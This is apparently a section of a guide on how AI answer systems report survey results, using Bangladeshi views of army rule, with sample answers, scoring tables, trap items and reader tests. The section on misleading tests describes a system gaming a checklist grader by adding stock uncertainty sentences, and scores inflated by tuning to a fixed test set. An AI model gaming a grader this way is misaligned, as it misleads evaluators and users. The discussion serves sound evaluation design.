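Even a reader who notices the date and understands why it matters may draw a conclusion the survey can't support. Someone who learns that support rose from 7% to 39% by 2018 may assume the trend continued and that a majority of Bangladeshis now favour army rule. These experiments don't show how often people do this. A builder can have the answer state that no World Values Survey result exists for later years, but can't assume this will stop readers from extrapolating.

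## Putting the parts into one answer

An answer that included every fact recommended so far would run to several paragraphs, and many users would stop reading after a sentence or two. A builder therefore has to decide which facts to put first and which to leave for users who read on, follow a link or ask again.

### The order of the facts

An answer should not mislead a reader who stops reading early, so its first sentence should give the year, the population, the question, both sides' shares and the name of the survey.

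If an old figure needs a warning, the warning comes next, because most users ask about the present. The change since earlier surveys follows, so that readers know the series ends in 2018 before they learn that support rose. Sampling error and "don't know" answers come last, unless they could change the conclusion.

This order can change depending on the user's question. If someone asks whether support has grown, the answer should start with the rise from 1996 to 2018. This recommendation is based only on reasoning, because the reader experiments described earlier didn't compare different orders.

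### Three answers to the same question

Suppose a user asks, "What do Bangladeshis think of army rule?" If there is room for only one sentence, the answer could be:

> In 2018, 61% of Bangladeshis who gave an opinion told World Values Survey interviewers that army rule was a bad way to govern the country, and 39% called it a good one.

The sentence has 32 words and leaves out the rise since 1996. The division takes priority because the user asked what people think, and "support has grown" would hide that most people with an opinion were opposed.

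A paragraph has room for the warning and the change:

> In 2018, 61% of Bangladeshis who gave an opinion told the World Values Survey that army rule was a bad way to govern the country, and 39% called it a good one. These figures are estimates from interviews with 1,200 adults. Support for army rule was much lower in 1996, when 7% of those with an opinion called it good. No World Values Survey result after 2018 is available, and Bangladesh has since changed governments twice, in 2024 and 2026.

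The 2024 change is especially relevant because the interim government, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), took office with the military's backing.

With a small table, the answer can show all three surveys:

> In 2018, 61% of Bangladeshis who gave an opinion told World Values Survey interviewers that army rule was a bad way to govern the country, and 39% called it a good one. Support for army rule was higher in each survey than in the one before. No newer World Values Survey result is available, and Bangladesh has had two changes of government since 2018. The table leaves out people who said they didn't know, who made up 18% of respondents in 1996 and 10% in 2002. Sampling error alone could make each figure wrong by up to about 3 points.

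| Of those who gave an opinion | August 1996 | August–September 2002 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called army rule good | 7% | 19% | 39% |
| Called army rule bad | 93% | 81% | 61% |
| Called it very bad (included above) | 70% | 48% | 39% |

The link can explain that Saha and colleagues calculated the 2018 shares and that the 2002 shares come from IHSN's unweighted counts.

Before sending either of the longer answers, the system should also check other pollsters' results. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society Barometer*, a 2023 survey of 30 countries, covered support for army rule. If its result for Bangladesh comes from a comparable question, the answer should include that result directly after the first sentence.

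### Two answers that fail

The following answer uses the same survey but overstates what it found:

> Today, 39.0% of Bangladeshis support military rule, according to IHSN. Support has surged since 1996 and is still growing, because young people don't remember the last dictatorship.

| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Today" | The interviews took place in 2018. |
| "39.0%" | A sample of 1,200 doesn't justify the decimal. |
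| "of Bangladeshis" | The figure leaves out people without an opinion. |
| "according to IHSN" | IHSN catalogued the survey but didn't conduct it. |
| "surged" | Surveys 22 years apart can't show a sudden rise. |
| "still growing" | The series ends in 2018. |
| "because young people don't remember" | The national percentages don't show why support rose. |
| No figure for opponents | The reader never learns that they were the majority. |

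Another answer contains almost nothing that could be wrong:

> Some people may support army rule in Bangladesh, while others may oppose it. Surveys have limitations and views can change, so it is difficult to say what people think.

A writer could replace "army rule in Bangladesh" with "the death penalty in Japan" without changing any other word. "Surveys have limitations" doesn't specify which surveys or what limitations. The last clause is also misleading, because interviewers asked Bangladeshis this question in three separate years. The user gets no figure, date or source to check.

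### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, addresses both kinds of failure. It asks Claude to be "calibrated" and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The first failed answer conveys too much confidence, and the evasive one conveys too little. Anthropic calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and considers them a breach of honesty.

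The constitution also forbids creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. An answer that mentioned only the 39% could do this. But Anthropic also wants replies without excessive caveats, so a long list of survey limitations after every percentage would also fall short of its standard. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

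On politics, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited opinions, lean towards balanced information and remain factually accurate. When Claude reports a survey result, accuracy has to determine the balance, so the answer should still make clear which side is larger.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the company wants its models to help users make their own decisions, without steering them towards an agenda. The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules in the February 2025 version, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Express uncertainty".

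Zvi lists the rule on uncertainty as a guideline, and OpenAI lets users and developers override most of the Model Spec's guidelines. So a company that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model could tell it to leave out uncertainty. Even a model that follows all these rules needs more specific instructions, because "Express uncertainty" doesn't cover giving the fieldwork date instead of the publication date.

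### How data journalists make the same choices

News organisations also have to fit uncertain figures into little space. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (Garro, Wisbar and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day workshop in May 2025 with 11 data journalists from seven newsrooms, six in Germany and one in Switzerland. The organisers looked for people who had already shown uncertainty in charts, so the group was probably more interested in the subject than most journalists.

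One participant recommended giving an election poll's average first and the range in brackets after it, as in "39% (36–42%)". But some teams leave ranges out of charts that follow several parties over time, because overlapping bands make the lines hard to tell apart. One team made an editorial choice not to emphasise overlapping ranges because it wanted to show that the CDU/CSU was ahead of the right-wing AfD. That choice would have made the result look more certain than it was, unless the lead was larger than its own margin of error.

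The journalists put short explanations in the text next to a chart. They can put more detail in boxes that open when a reader points at part of the chart, or in stories that explain it step by step as the reader scrolls. Calculating, drawing and explaining uncertainty takes time, so journalists show it more often in large projects than in daily news. Time is less of an obstacle for an AI system, because software can supply the range every time once the builder has stored it with the percentage.

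The participants knew little about what their readers understand. They relied on clicks, reader comments and the share of people who finished an article, and often decided by intuition whether to show uncertainty. They wanted studies that compare charts with and without uncertainty. Their experience is useful, but it isn't evidence that readers understand the result. Garro and colleagues also caution that one workshop with German-speaking journalists can't represent newsrooms in general.

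### When surveys disagree

Some conflicts between surveys disappear once the system compares the questions. The Diplomat's *What Do Bangladeshis Think About Democracy, Human Rights and Elections* (2023) covers two polls from that year by different pollsters. In one, 91% of Bangladeshis said it was important to live in a democratically governed country, and in the other, 50% said democracy in Bangladesh was in good or very good shape. People can value democracy and still think their country has too little of it, so both figures may be right.

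Voting intentions before the February 2026 election are harder to reconcile. The Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star reported an Innovision survey in which 41.7% would vote for the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) and 31.6% for Jamaat-e-Islami, an Islamist party. Some respondents wanted an election by June 2025, so the interviews took place before July 2025. In BIGD's *Pulse Survey July 2025* (2025), the parties had only 12% and 10.4%. A chatbot that compared the published figures would report that the BNP had lost more than two thirds of its support.

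The two pollsters calculated their percentages for different groups. BIGD's party shares must be percentages of all respondents, although BIGD describes them as shares of "those who disclosed their voting preference". They add up to nearly 100% only if you include the 49% who were undecided and the 14.4% who declined to answer. Innovision's shares for the four main parties add up to 92% without any undecided people, so its figures cover only those who named a party.

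| | Innovision, by mid-2025 | BIGD, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| BNP, as published | 41.7% | 12% |
| BNP, among those who named a party | 41.7% | 33–37% |
| Jamaat, among those who named a party | 31.6% | 28–32% |
| BNP, among all respondents | 17–27% | 12% |

The ranges for BIGD depend on how many people named smaller parties. The range for Innovision comes from an ambiguous sentence in the newspaper, which reports that 62% had decided and 65.7% expressed a clear choice. The 65.7% could be a share of all respondents or only of those who had decided.

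Most of the 30-point gap therefore comes from counting different people. The rest may reflect a real change, differences in method, or reluctance to name a party. *Preference Falsification* (Lee and Uddin, 2025) uses the term in its title, which means publicly misstating one's real view, to interpret surveys taken as Bangladesh grew more autocratic.

If a user asks which party Bangladeshis supported in 2025, the answer could be:

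> Surveys in 2025 found different gaps in support between the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) and Jamaat-e-Islami. In an Innovision survey published in the first half of the year, the BNP led 42% to 32% among people who named a party. In July, BIGD found a smaller lead, roughly 35% to 30%. About half of BIGD's respondents hadn't decided how to vote.

The answer reports both results on the same basis and doesn't average them, because an average would describe neither survey. It also doesn't claim that the BNP led in BIGD's survey, because the parties were only 1.6 points apart among all respondents, and a simple random sample would need about 3,400 people for that gap to exceed its margin of error. A user who asks about support today should hear about the 2026 election before either poll.

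### When no survey covers the group

Survey results often leave out small religious communities or combine them with others. In Prothom Alo's report on the 2026 survey by Doppler Opinion Research, 97.1% of Muslims, 82% of Hindus and 81.1% of "Buddhists and Christians" felt safe practising their religion openly. The combined figure can't show what share of Buddhists felt safe, because Buddhists and Christians may have answered differently.

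The decimal also suggests more precision than such a small group is likely to allow. Thirty people out of 37 would be 81.1%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The published percentages imply that roughly one in eight respondents was Hindu, Buddhist or Christian, but they don't show how many belonged to each religion. A national sample of 1,200 would include about 12 people from a community that makes up 1% of the population.

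If a user asks whether Bangladeshi Buddhists feel free to practise their religion, the answer could be:

> I found no survey with enough Bangladeshi Buddhists to report their views separately. In a 2026 telephone survey by Doppler Opinion Research, about eight in ten Buddhists and Christians, counted together, said they felt safe practising their religion openly, compared with 97% of Muslims. The Buddhist and Christian communities are both small, so the combined figure is probably based on few interviews.

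The answer leaves out the national figure of 95%, which mainly reflects the Muslim majority. The system could add a statement by a Buddhist organisation if it found one, but it should present this as the organisation's position, since the statement wouldn't show how many Buddhists agree.

### Spoken answers, follow-up questions and copies

People using a voice assistant can't scan a table or easily go back to a number, so the one-sentence answer works better aloud with rounded shares: "In 2018, about six in ten Bangladeshis with an opinion thought army rule was a bad way to govern, and about four in ten thought it was a good one, according to the World Values Survey." The assistant can then offer to explain how opinion had changed. The reader experiments described earlier used written text, so they don't show whether listeners would remember the year.

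In a chat, many of the details that would make the first answer too long can wait for follow-up questions. But each reply needs its own date and source, because the user may copy only that reply. The system also has to search again if the subject changes. Someone who asks "And what do they think of the army itself?" needs a different survey, such as Prothom Alo's from 2025, in which 52.2% described the army's role in the 2024 uprising as good. Without a new search, the model might reuse the 39% from its first answer.

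Coverage of the Open Society Foundations' 2023 survey shows how a result changes as people retell it. The organisation reported that 86% of respondents across 30 countries wanted to live in a democratic state. The Daily Star's *91pc Bangladeshis prefer democracy* dates the interviews to "between May and July this year", so anyone who sees the sentence without the article's date can't tell which year it means. In his 2023 Daily Star column *Do Bangladeshis want democracy?*, Kamal Ahmed calls the survey "recent", gives no interview dates, and describes the wish to live in a democracy as "faith in democracy".

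Ahmed also combines support for army rule with support for a leader who ignores parliament and elections. He writes that either kind of authoritarian rule appeals to nearly one third of respondents globally and to almost twice that share in Bangladesh. He gives no separate figure for army rule, but a chatbot that used only his column could report that nearly two thirds of Bangladeshis favoured it in 2023. That would look like a dramatic rise from the 39% in 2018.

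Builders can help readers keep track of a figure's date by putting the year in the same clause as the percentage, as in "39% favoured army rule in 2018". If an answer instead says "Support was 39%. The interviews took place in 2018", someone who copies only the first sentence loses the date. Repeating the year with every figure is slightly clumsy, but it also helps when another program shortens the text. A chatbot's copy button could automatically add the survey's name and fieldwork date, in case the user selects a sentence that contains neither.

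## Testing whether the answers are right and understood

A system that follows all the advice so far can still give wrong dates, and none of the audits described earlier measured how often chatbots do this with opinion surveys. A builder therefore needs an answer test, which compares the system's replies with survey records, and a reader test, because people can misunderstand an accurate answer.

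### Choosing the questions

The questions should come from repeated surveys and cover several patterns of change. If support rose in every case, a system that always wrote "support has grown" would get full marks.

Saha and colleagues offer a convenient pool of WVS and ISSP questions, each with at least 500 respondents per country and wave. But a random draw of 200 from their 10,360 pairs of surveys would contain about 50 pairs with stable views, 107 with a moderate shift, 35 with a strong shift and only 8 with a very strong shift. Quotas would be better, such as 50 questions for each group in this table.

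| Group | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing | The difference exceeds its margin of error | 46.5% in France agreed in 2010 that people worry too much about the environment and too little about prices and jobs, and 17.4% in 2020 |
| Reversing | At least three surveys show a clear move and a clear return | 75%, 62% and 76% of Bangladeshis thought their country was heading in the right direction |
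| Stable | The whole range for the change lies within 3 points of zero | 5% in two surveys of 1,200 people |
| Unclear | The range is wider but includes zero, or the surveys aren't comparable | 48% and 51% in two surveys of 1,000 people |

Because Saha and colleagues pair only the oldest and newest surveys, the builder has to check the surveys in between to find reversals. Stable cases are hard to find near 50%, where even two surveys of 1,200 people leave a margin of error of 4 points on the change. Questions on which nearly everyone agrees are better sources of stable cases.

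The builder should also divide the questions evenly among world regions. With the seven regions that Saha and colleagues use, six out of seven questions would be about countries outside the West, where the models' memory was least reliable after large shifts. Each region would have only 28 or 29 questions, so an error rate of 15% in one region would have a margin of error of 13 points. That many questions would be enough to reveal a serious problem in a region but not to rank the regions.

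The correct answers need dates too. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that researchers still widely use old factual tests that nobody has systematically updated. If the answer key still has a country's old WVS results after new ones are published, a system will lose marks for being up to date. The builder should check for newer surveys before each run.

### Scoring each part of an answer

Each answer should get seven separate marks, because a system can be good at one part and bad at another. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten AI models with web search. Claude Haiku misrepresented its source in 12.3% of citations but chose an unsuitable type of source in 30.1%. The figures for GPT-5 were 42.3% and 8.0%. Averaging each model's two rates would have made the models look fairly similar.

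| Part | What the answer must do | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Match the record after rounding, for the right question and answer options | Giving the share who said "very bad" as the share opposed |
| Fieldwork date | Give the year of the interviews, or the months if they matter | Using the publication year |
| Source | Name the survey or pollster | Crediting the archive |
| Population | Name the group and say if the figure leaves out people without an opinion | Applying a national figure to a minority |
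| Stated uncertainty | Mention it where it could change the conclusion, with the right margin | Presenting the margin as the largest possible error |
| Division | Give both sides' shares and show which is larger | Mentioning only one side |
| Verb of change | Use the verb that the data support | Writing "rose" for a difference within the margin |

The marks should be "right", "wrong", "missing" and "not needed". "Wrong" and "missing" should be separate marks because a wrong date misleads the reader, while a missing one leaves a gap the reader may notice.

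Suppose a system writes, "In 2020, 17% of people in France agreed that people worry too much about the environment and too little about prices and jobs, down from 47% in 2010, according to the ISSP." The figures, source and verb are right. The dates are right only if the French interviews took place in those years, which the builder has to check. The answer omits the share who disagreed and the fact that the figures exclude people without an opinion. It doesn't need a margin of error, because even with only 500 respondents in each survey, the drop would be more than five times its margin.

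The answer's verb needs a separate table because some wrong verbs are worse than others. The rows show what the data support, and the columns show the answer's wording. "Reversed" stands for any wording that describes a shift in opinion followed by a return.

| Data support | "Rose" | "Fell" | "Reversed" | "Changed little" | "No clear change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Right | Wrong direction | Invented turn | Missed change | Missed change |
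| Fell | Wrong direction | Right | Invented turn | Missed change | Missed change |
| Reversed | Missed turn | Missed turn | Right | Missed turn | Missed turn |
| Changed little | False change | False change | False change | Right | Too cautious |
| No clear change | False change | False change | False change | Unproven stability | Right |
| Cannot be compared | Invalid comparison | Invalid comparison | Invalid comparison | Invalid comparison | Invalid comparison |

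The builder replaces the label in each cell with the number of answers that fall there, and reports the share of answers in each row that were right. In the last row, the right response is to decline the comparison. An answer that uses "is rising" should count as wrong even where the data support "rose".

### Repeating the questions

Chatbots often give different answers when asked the same question again. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared pairs of successive searches for the same words, using only pairs where Google showed an AI summary both times. The text was identical in 0.06% of pairs, and the set of cited pages was identical in 0.24%. The searches were for trending topics, so changes in the news may explain some of the differences.

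*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compared the websites cited in repeated runs. Of the sites cited in either of two answers, about 30% appeared in both for Gemini, 40% to 42% for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 50% for Perplexity. Sources may also vary more for less discussed subjects. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, results from smaller communities were considerably less reproducible. A system that gives consistent answers about the United States may therefore be less consistent about Bangladesh, although the audit didn't test questions about countries.

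The test results need a margin of error, as a survey's do. If a system gives 30 wrong dates in 200 questions, the error rate is 15%, and the margin is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.05

or 5 points either way. Asking each question five times produces 1,000 answers, but putting 1,000 into the formula would give a margin of 2.2 points, which is too small. Five answers to one question resemble each other, as neighbours do in a cluster sample. The builder can avoid this mistake by calculating the share of wrong dates for each question and then treating the results as 200 numbers.

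Repeated runs also show whether errors are limited to certain questions or spread across all of them. An error rate of 15% could mean that 30 questions always get the wrong date, perhaps because their records contain errors. It could also mean that every question gets a wrong date 15% of the time, so about 56% of the questions would have at least one wrong date in five runs. Correcting records would fix the first problem but not the second.

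The 15% doesn't show how often ordinary users get a wrong date, because the builder chose the mix of questions. To estimate that rate, the builder would have to weight the results by how often users ask each type of question.

### Trap items

A trap item is a test question designed so that a particular mistake produces a recognisable wrong answer.

| Trap | Answer that reveals the mistake |
|---|---|
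| An article dated October 2026 reports a 2018 survey | "In 2026, 39% ..." |
| The data file for a 1996 survey has 2018 in its name | The 1996 percentage with the year 2018 |
| The software swaps the dates on which it fetched two pages | A different percentage, although the texts haven't changed |
| The top search result is about confidence in the army | 90% support for army rule |
| The user asks why support rose between 2021 and 2023 | An explanation of a change that no survey measured |
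| No survey covers the group | The national figure, presented as the group's view |

For the first trap, the builder can write a short news story about an invented survey, with the publication date at the top and the year of the interviews near the end. Because the survey is invented, the model can't know its result from training. The story belongs in a private test collection, since a fake article on the open web could mislead users.

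Where the article gives the year also matters, because a system may read only the short extract in the search results. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on facts that had changed after their training. On 8 August 2026, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched once, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

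When Luna used its own web search, it opened no page in 53.6% of cases. In a controlled comparison of seven model set-ups, 6.4% of answers based only on search extracts were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. Harder questions could explain part of that gap, but Walters and colleagues also tested some models with the right page in the prompt. gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs when it had to find the page itself, and none when it was given the page.

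A builder can use the same method to locate errors. If the system gives the wrong date in normal use but the right one when it receives the correct survey record, the problem is in the search. If it is wrong both times, the problem is in the writing.

Every trap also needs a control, a matching item without the trap. Walters and colleagues paired outdated claims with true ones and included facts that had not changed. For the newly dated article, the control could be the same story with a survey from October 2026. A system that never gives a date would pass the trap but fail the control. The builder should report trap results separately from the main error rate, which would otherwise depend on how many traps the test contains.

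### Checking an automated grader

Marking 200 questions, with five runs per question and seven marks per run, requires 7,000 decisions. Software can compare percentages and years with the record, but deciding whether an answer conveys the division properly requires judgement. A language model can help with those decisions if the builder first compares its marks with those of human coders.

Walters and colleagues limited what their grading model could do. Ordinary code decided whatever it could. The model then looked for support in the cited page and had to provide an exact quotation, which code checked against the page. The model could pass an answer but not fail one, so people made every negative decision that required judgement. A person who regraded 194 of the model's passes without seeing its decisions agreed with 181, so even with these limits, about one pass in fifteen was disputed.

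Human coders also disagree, so they need clear rules. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment with outdated documents, two PhD students labelled 200 answers to check the automated grader. They initially agreed on only 152 (76%), and a third person settled the other 48. If the builder's coders disagree that often about whether an answer shows division, the definition probably needs work before anyone concludes that the grader is at fault.

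People and the grader must also assess the same claims. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts first chose which claims to check in AI-written research reports, and their agreement with the grader on citations was only 50% to 63%. When both assessed the same claims, agreement rose to 69% on whether the sources fully supported a claim and 75% on whether each citation was relevant. The grader was usually more lenient than the experts. A single question about which answer is better can't validate seven separate marks. Hwang and colleagues recommend collecting human labels for each mark, with instructions that mirror the grader's.

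The sample for this check should include plenty of errors. If 15% of the answers are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain only about 15 errors, too few to show how many the grader misses. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a system for checking citations in legal answers, used 37 cases for each of its grader's four verdicts. Two coders, who didn't know the verdicts or the quotas, agreed on 131 of the 148 cases. After sampling by verdict, the builder has to weight the results back to the normal mix of verdicts.

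In that study, the coders saw only the claims that the software had extracted from each answer, so they could not find claims it had missed. A builder should have people read some answers in full. These readers might find a second, undated percentage that the grader never assessed.

Seo and colleagues used 200 cases and three coders for each type of judgement. Agreement between their grader and the majority of coders, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.79 to 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their scale for how faithfully an answer reflects its source has five levels, which distinguish a missing qualifier or a reversed direction from a claim that the source doesn't contain. A builder could use similar levels for survey answers, since "39% support army rule" and "61% support army rule" are both wrong, but to different degrees.

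The builder can also correct the final score for the grader's known errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give this formula:

corrected share of right answers = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share the grader marks as right, q₁ is the share of truly right answers that it passes, and q₀ is the share of truly wrong answers that it catches. Suppose a lenient grader passes 98% of the answers that describe the division correctly but catches only 60% of those that don't. If it marks 85% of all answers as right, the corrected share is

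(0.85 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) ≈ 0.78

So about 22% of the answers describe the division wrongly, not 15%. The correction also adds uncertainty, because q₀ and q₁ are estimates. With 200 test answers and a human check of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the margin of error grows from 5 percentage points to roughly 10.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the same correction for several models without justification, because the grader may make different mistakes with each. Even a small error left after correction can make the worse of two nearly tied systems score higher.

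### Testing what readers understand

For the reader test, the builder randomly assigns people to one of three answers about the same survey. Using Bangladesh, these could be:

- **Bare:** "61% of Bangladeshis think army rule is a bad way to govern the country, and 39% think it is a good one."
- **Dated:** "In 2018, 61% of Bangladeshis thought army rule was a bad way to govern the country, and 39% thought it was a good one."
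- **Fully qualified:** the paragraph in the previous section, which adds the survey's name, the sample, the 1996 result and the changes of government.

Everyone then answers the same questions. "The answer doesn't say" must be an option, because it is sometimes correct.

| Question | Correct response | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| What might the figure for support be today? Give a lowest and a highest value. | No single correct number | A range no wider than 36–42% |
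| When did the interviews take place? | 2018, or "doesn't say" for the bare answer | This year |
| Of every 100 people with an opinion, how many disagreed with the majority? | 39 | A very small number, or "between 36 and 42 depending on the person" |
| Had opinion changed since 1996? | Support had risen, or "doesn't say" for the bare and dated answers | "No", or "people changed their minds" |

The question about today should come first, because asking about the interview date would alert people to the date. It is also the most informative question, since someone can copy "2018" from the answer without considering what it implies. A reader who understands that the figure is old should give a wider range for today than sampling error alone would justify, and the builder can compare the share who do so across the three groups.

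The number of participants depends on how small an improvement the builder wants to detect. An approximate formula for each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct responses in the two groups being compared. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of this size in four out of five experiments. For a rise from 50% to 60%, the formula gives about 385, and a slightly more exact version gives 388.

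| Rise in correct responses | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | About 1,570 |
| 50% to 60% | About 390 |
| 50% to 70% | About 95 |
| 80% to 90% | About 200 |

Three groups of 390 total 1,170 people. The builder should choose one main question and one main comparison beforehand, because testing four questions across three pairs of groups means twelve tests, each of which could give a false positive.

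Some of the readers should come from the population the answer describes. Bangladeshis know when their government fell, so they may use the year more than readers elsewhere. They may also object to "army rule" as a translation or distrust a foreign survey. The builder would need about 390 Bangladeshis in each group to detect the same 10-point rise. An online panel alone would probably miss many villagers. Testing whether an answer helps Bangladeshis 10 points more than other readers would take about twice as many people per group in both populations.

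The test should also cover several surveys, including some in which opinion was stable. If it used only the Bangladesh survey, the builder would learn how people read one striking result, but not how they read dated statements in general.

Written responses can reveal misunderstandings that fixed options miss. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), people rated about 10% of the students' written answers, and GPT-4o scored the whole set only after it had met standards the researchers set in advance. A builder could do the same with readers' explanations of why they chose a range.

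### How the tests can mislead

A system can score well on a checklist by adding the same sentence to every reply, such as "Surveys have margins of error, and opinions can change." The grader should give credit for a statement of uncertainty only when it is correct and specific to the survey. It should also take off points for warnings on control items that don't need them. Otherwise, a builder who tries to raise the score will make the answers longer without telling users anything more.

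Tests can also penalise a system for saying it has no evidence. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, compared several ways of answering scientific questions from supplied documents. GPT-5.5 scored highest for relevance, at 0.76, but only 0.42 for whether its cited documents supported its claims. A system that removed weak evidence and unsupported citations scored 0.48 for relevance and 0.76 for support. The relevance score penalised it for declining to answer when it lacked evidence. The experiment used only 47 questions and a single grading model whose scores nobody had checked against human grading, so the exact scores mean little. A test of survey answers must still count "I found no survey" as right when none exists and wrong when the database contains one.

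The format of the test can change the system's behaviour. To make grading easier, Walters and colleagues ended most prompts by asking for a fixed answer line that allowed "cannot verify". In a check without web search, Luna's acceptance of false claims was 17.5 points lower with this line than with ordinary prose. A builder who asked for the percentage, year and source in separate fields might likewise get better dates than users do. The test should use ordinary questions and let the grader find the facts in the reply.

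If the builder keeps adjusting the system until it passes the same 200 questions, its score will rise faster than the quality of its answers to new questions. The builder can reduce this problem by keeping half of the questions hidden until the final run and replacing some each time.

The reader test has a different weakness. People may trust the fully qualified answer more just because it looks thorough, so the builder should measure trust separately from understanding and vary the quality of the survey. For example, some participants could see a result from a survey of 1,200 people and others the same result from a survey of 150. If both groups trust it equally, the qualifications have made the answer more persuasive without helping readers judge the evidence.

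Participants in an experiment also read more carefully than someone checking a phone. A builder can ask a few real users one question, such as which year the figure came from, some minutes after they receive an answer. A smaller share will probably get it right than in the experiment, but that share is a better guide to what including the date achieves in everyday use.
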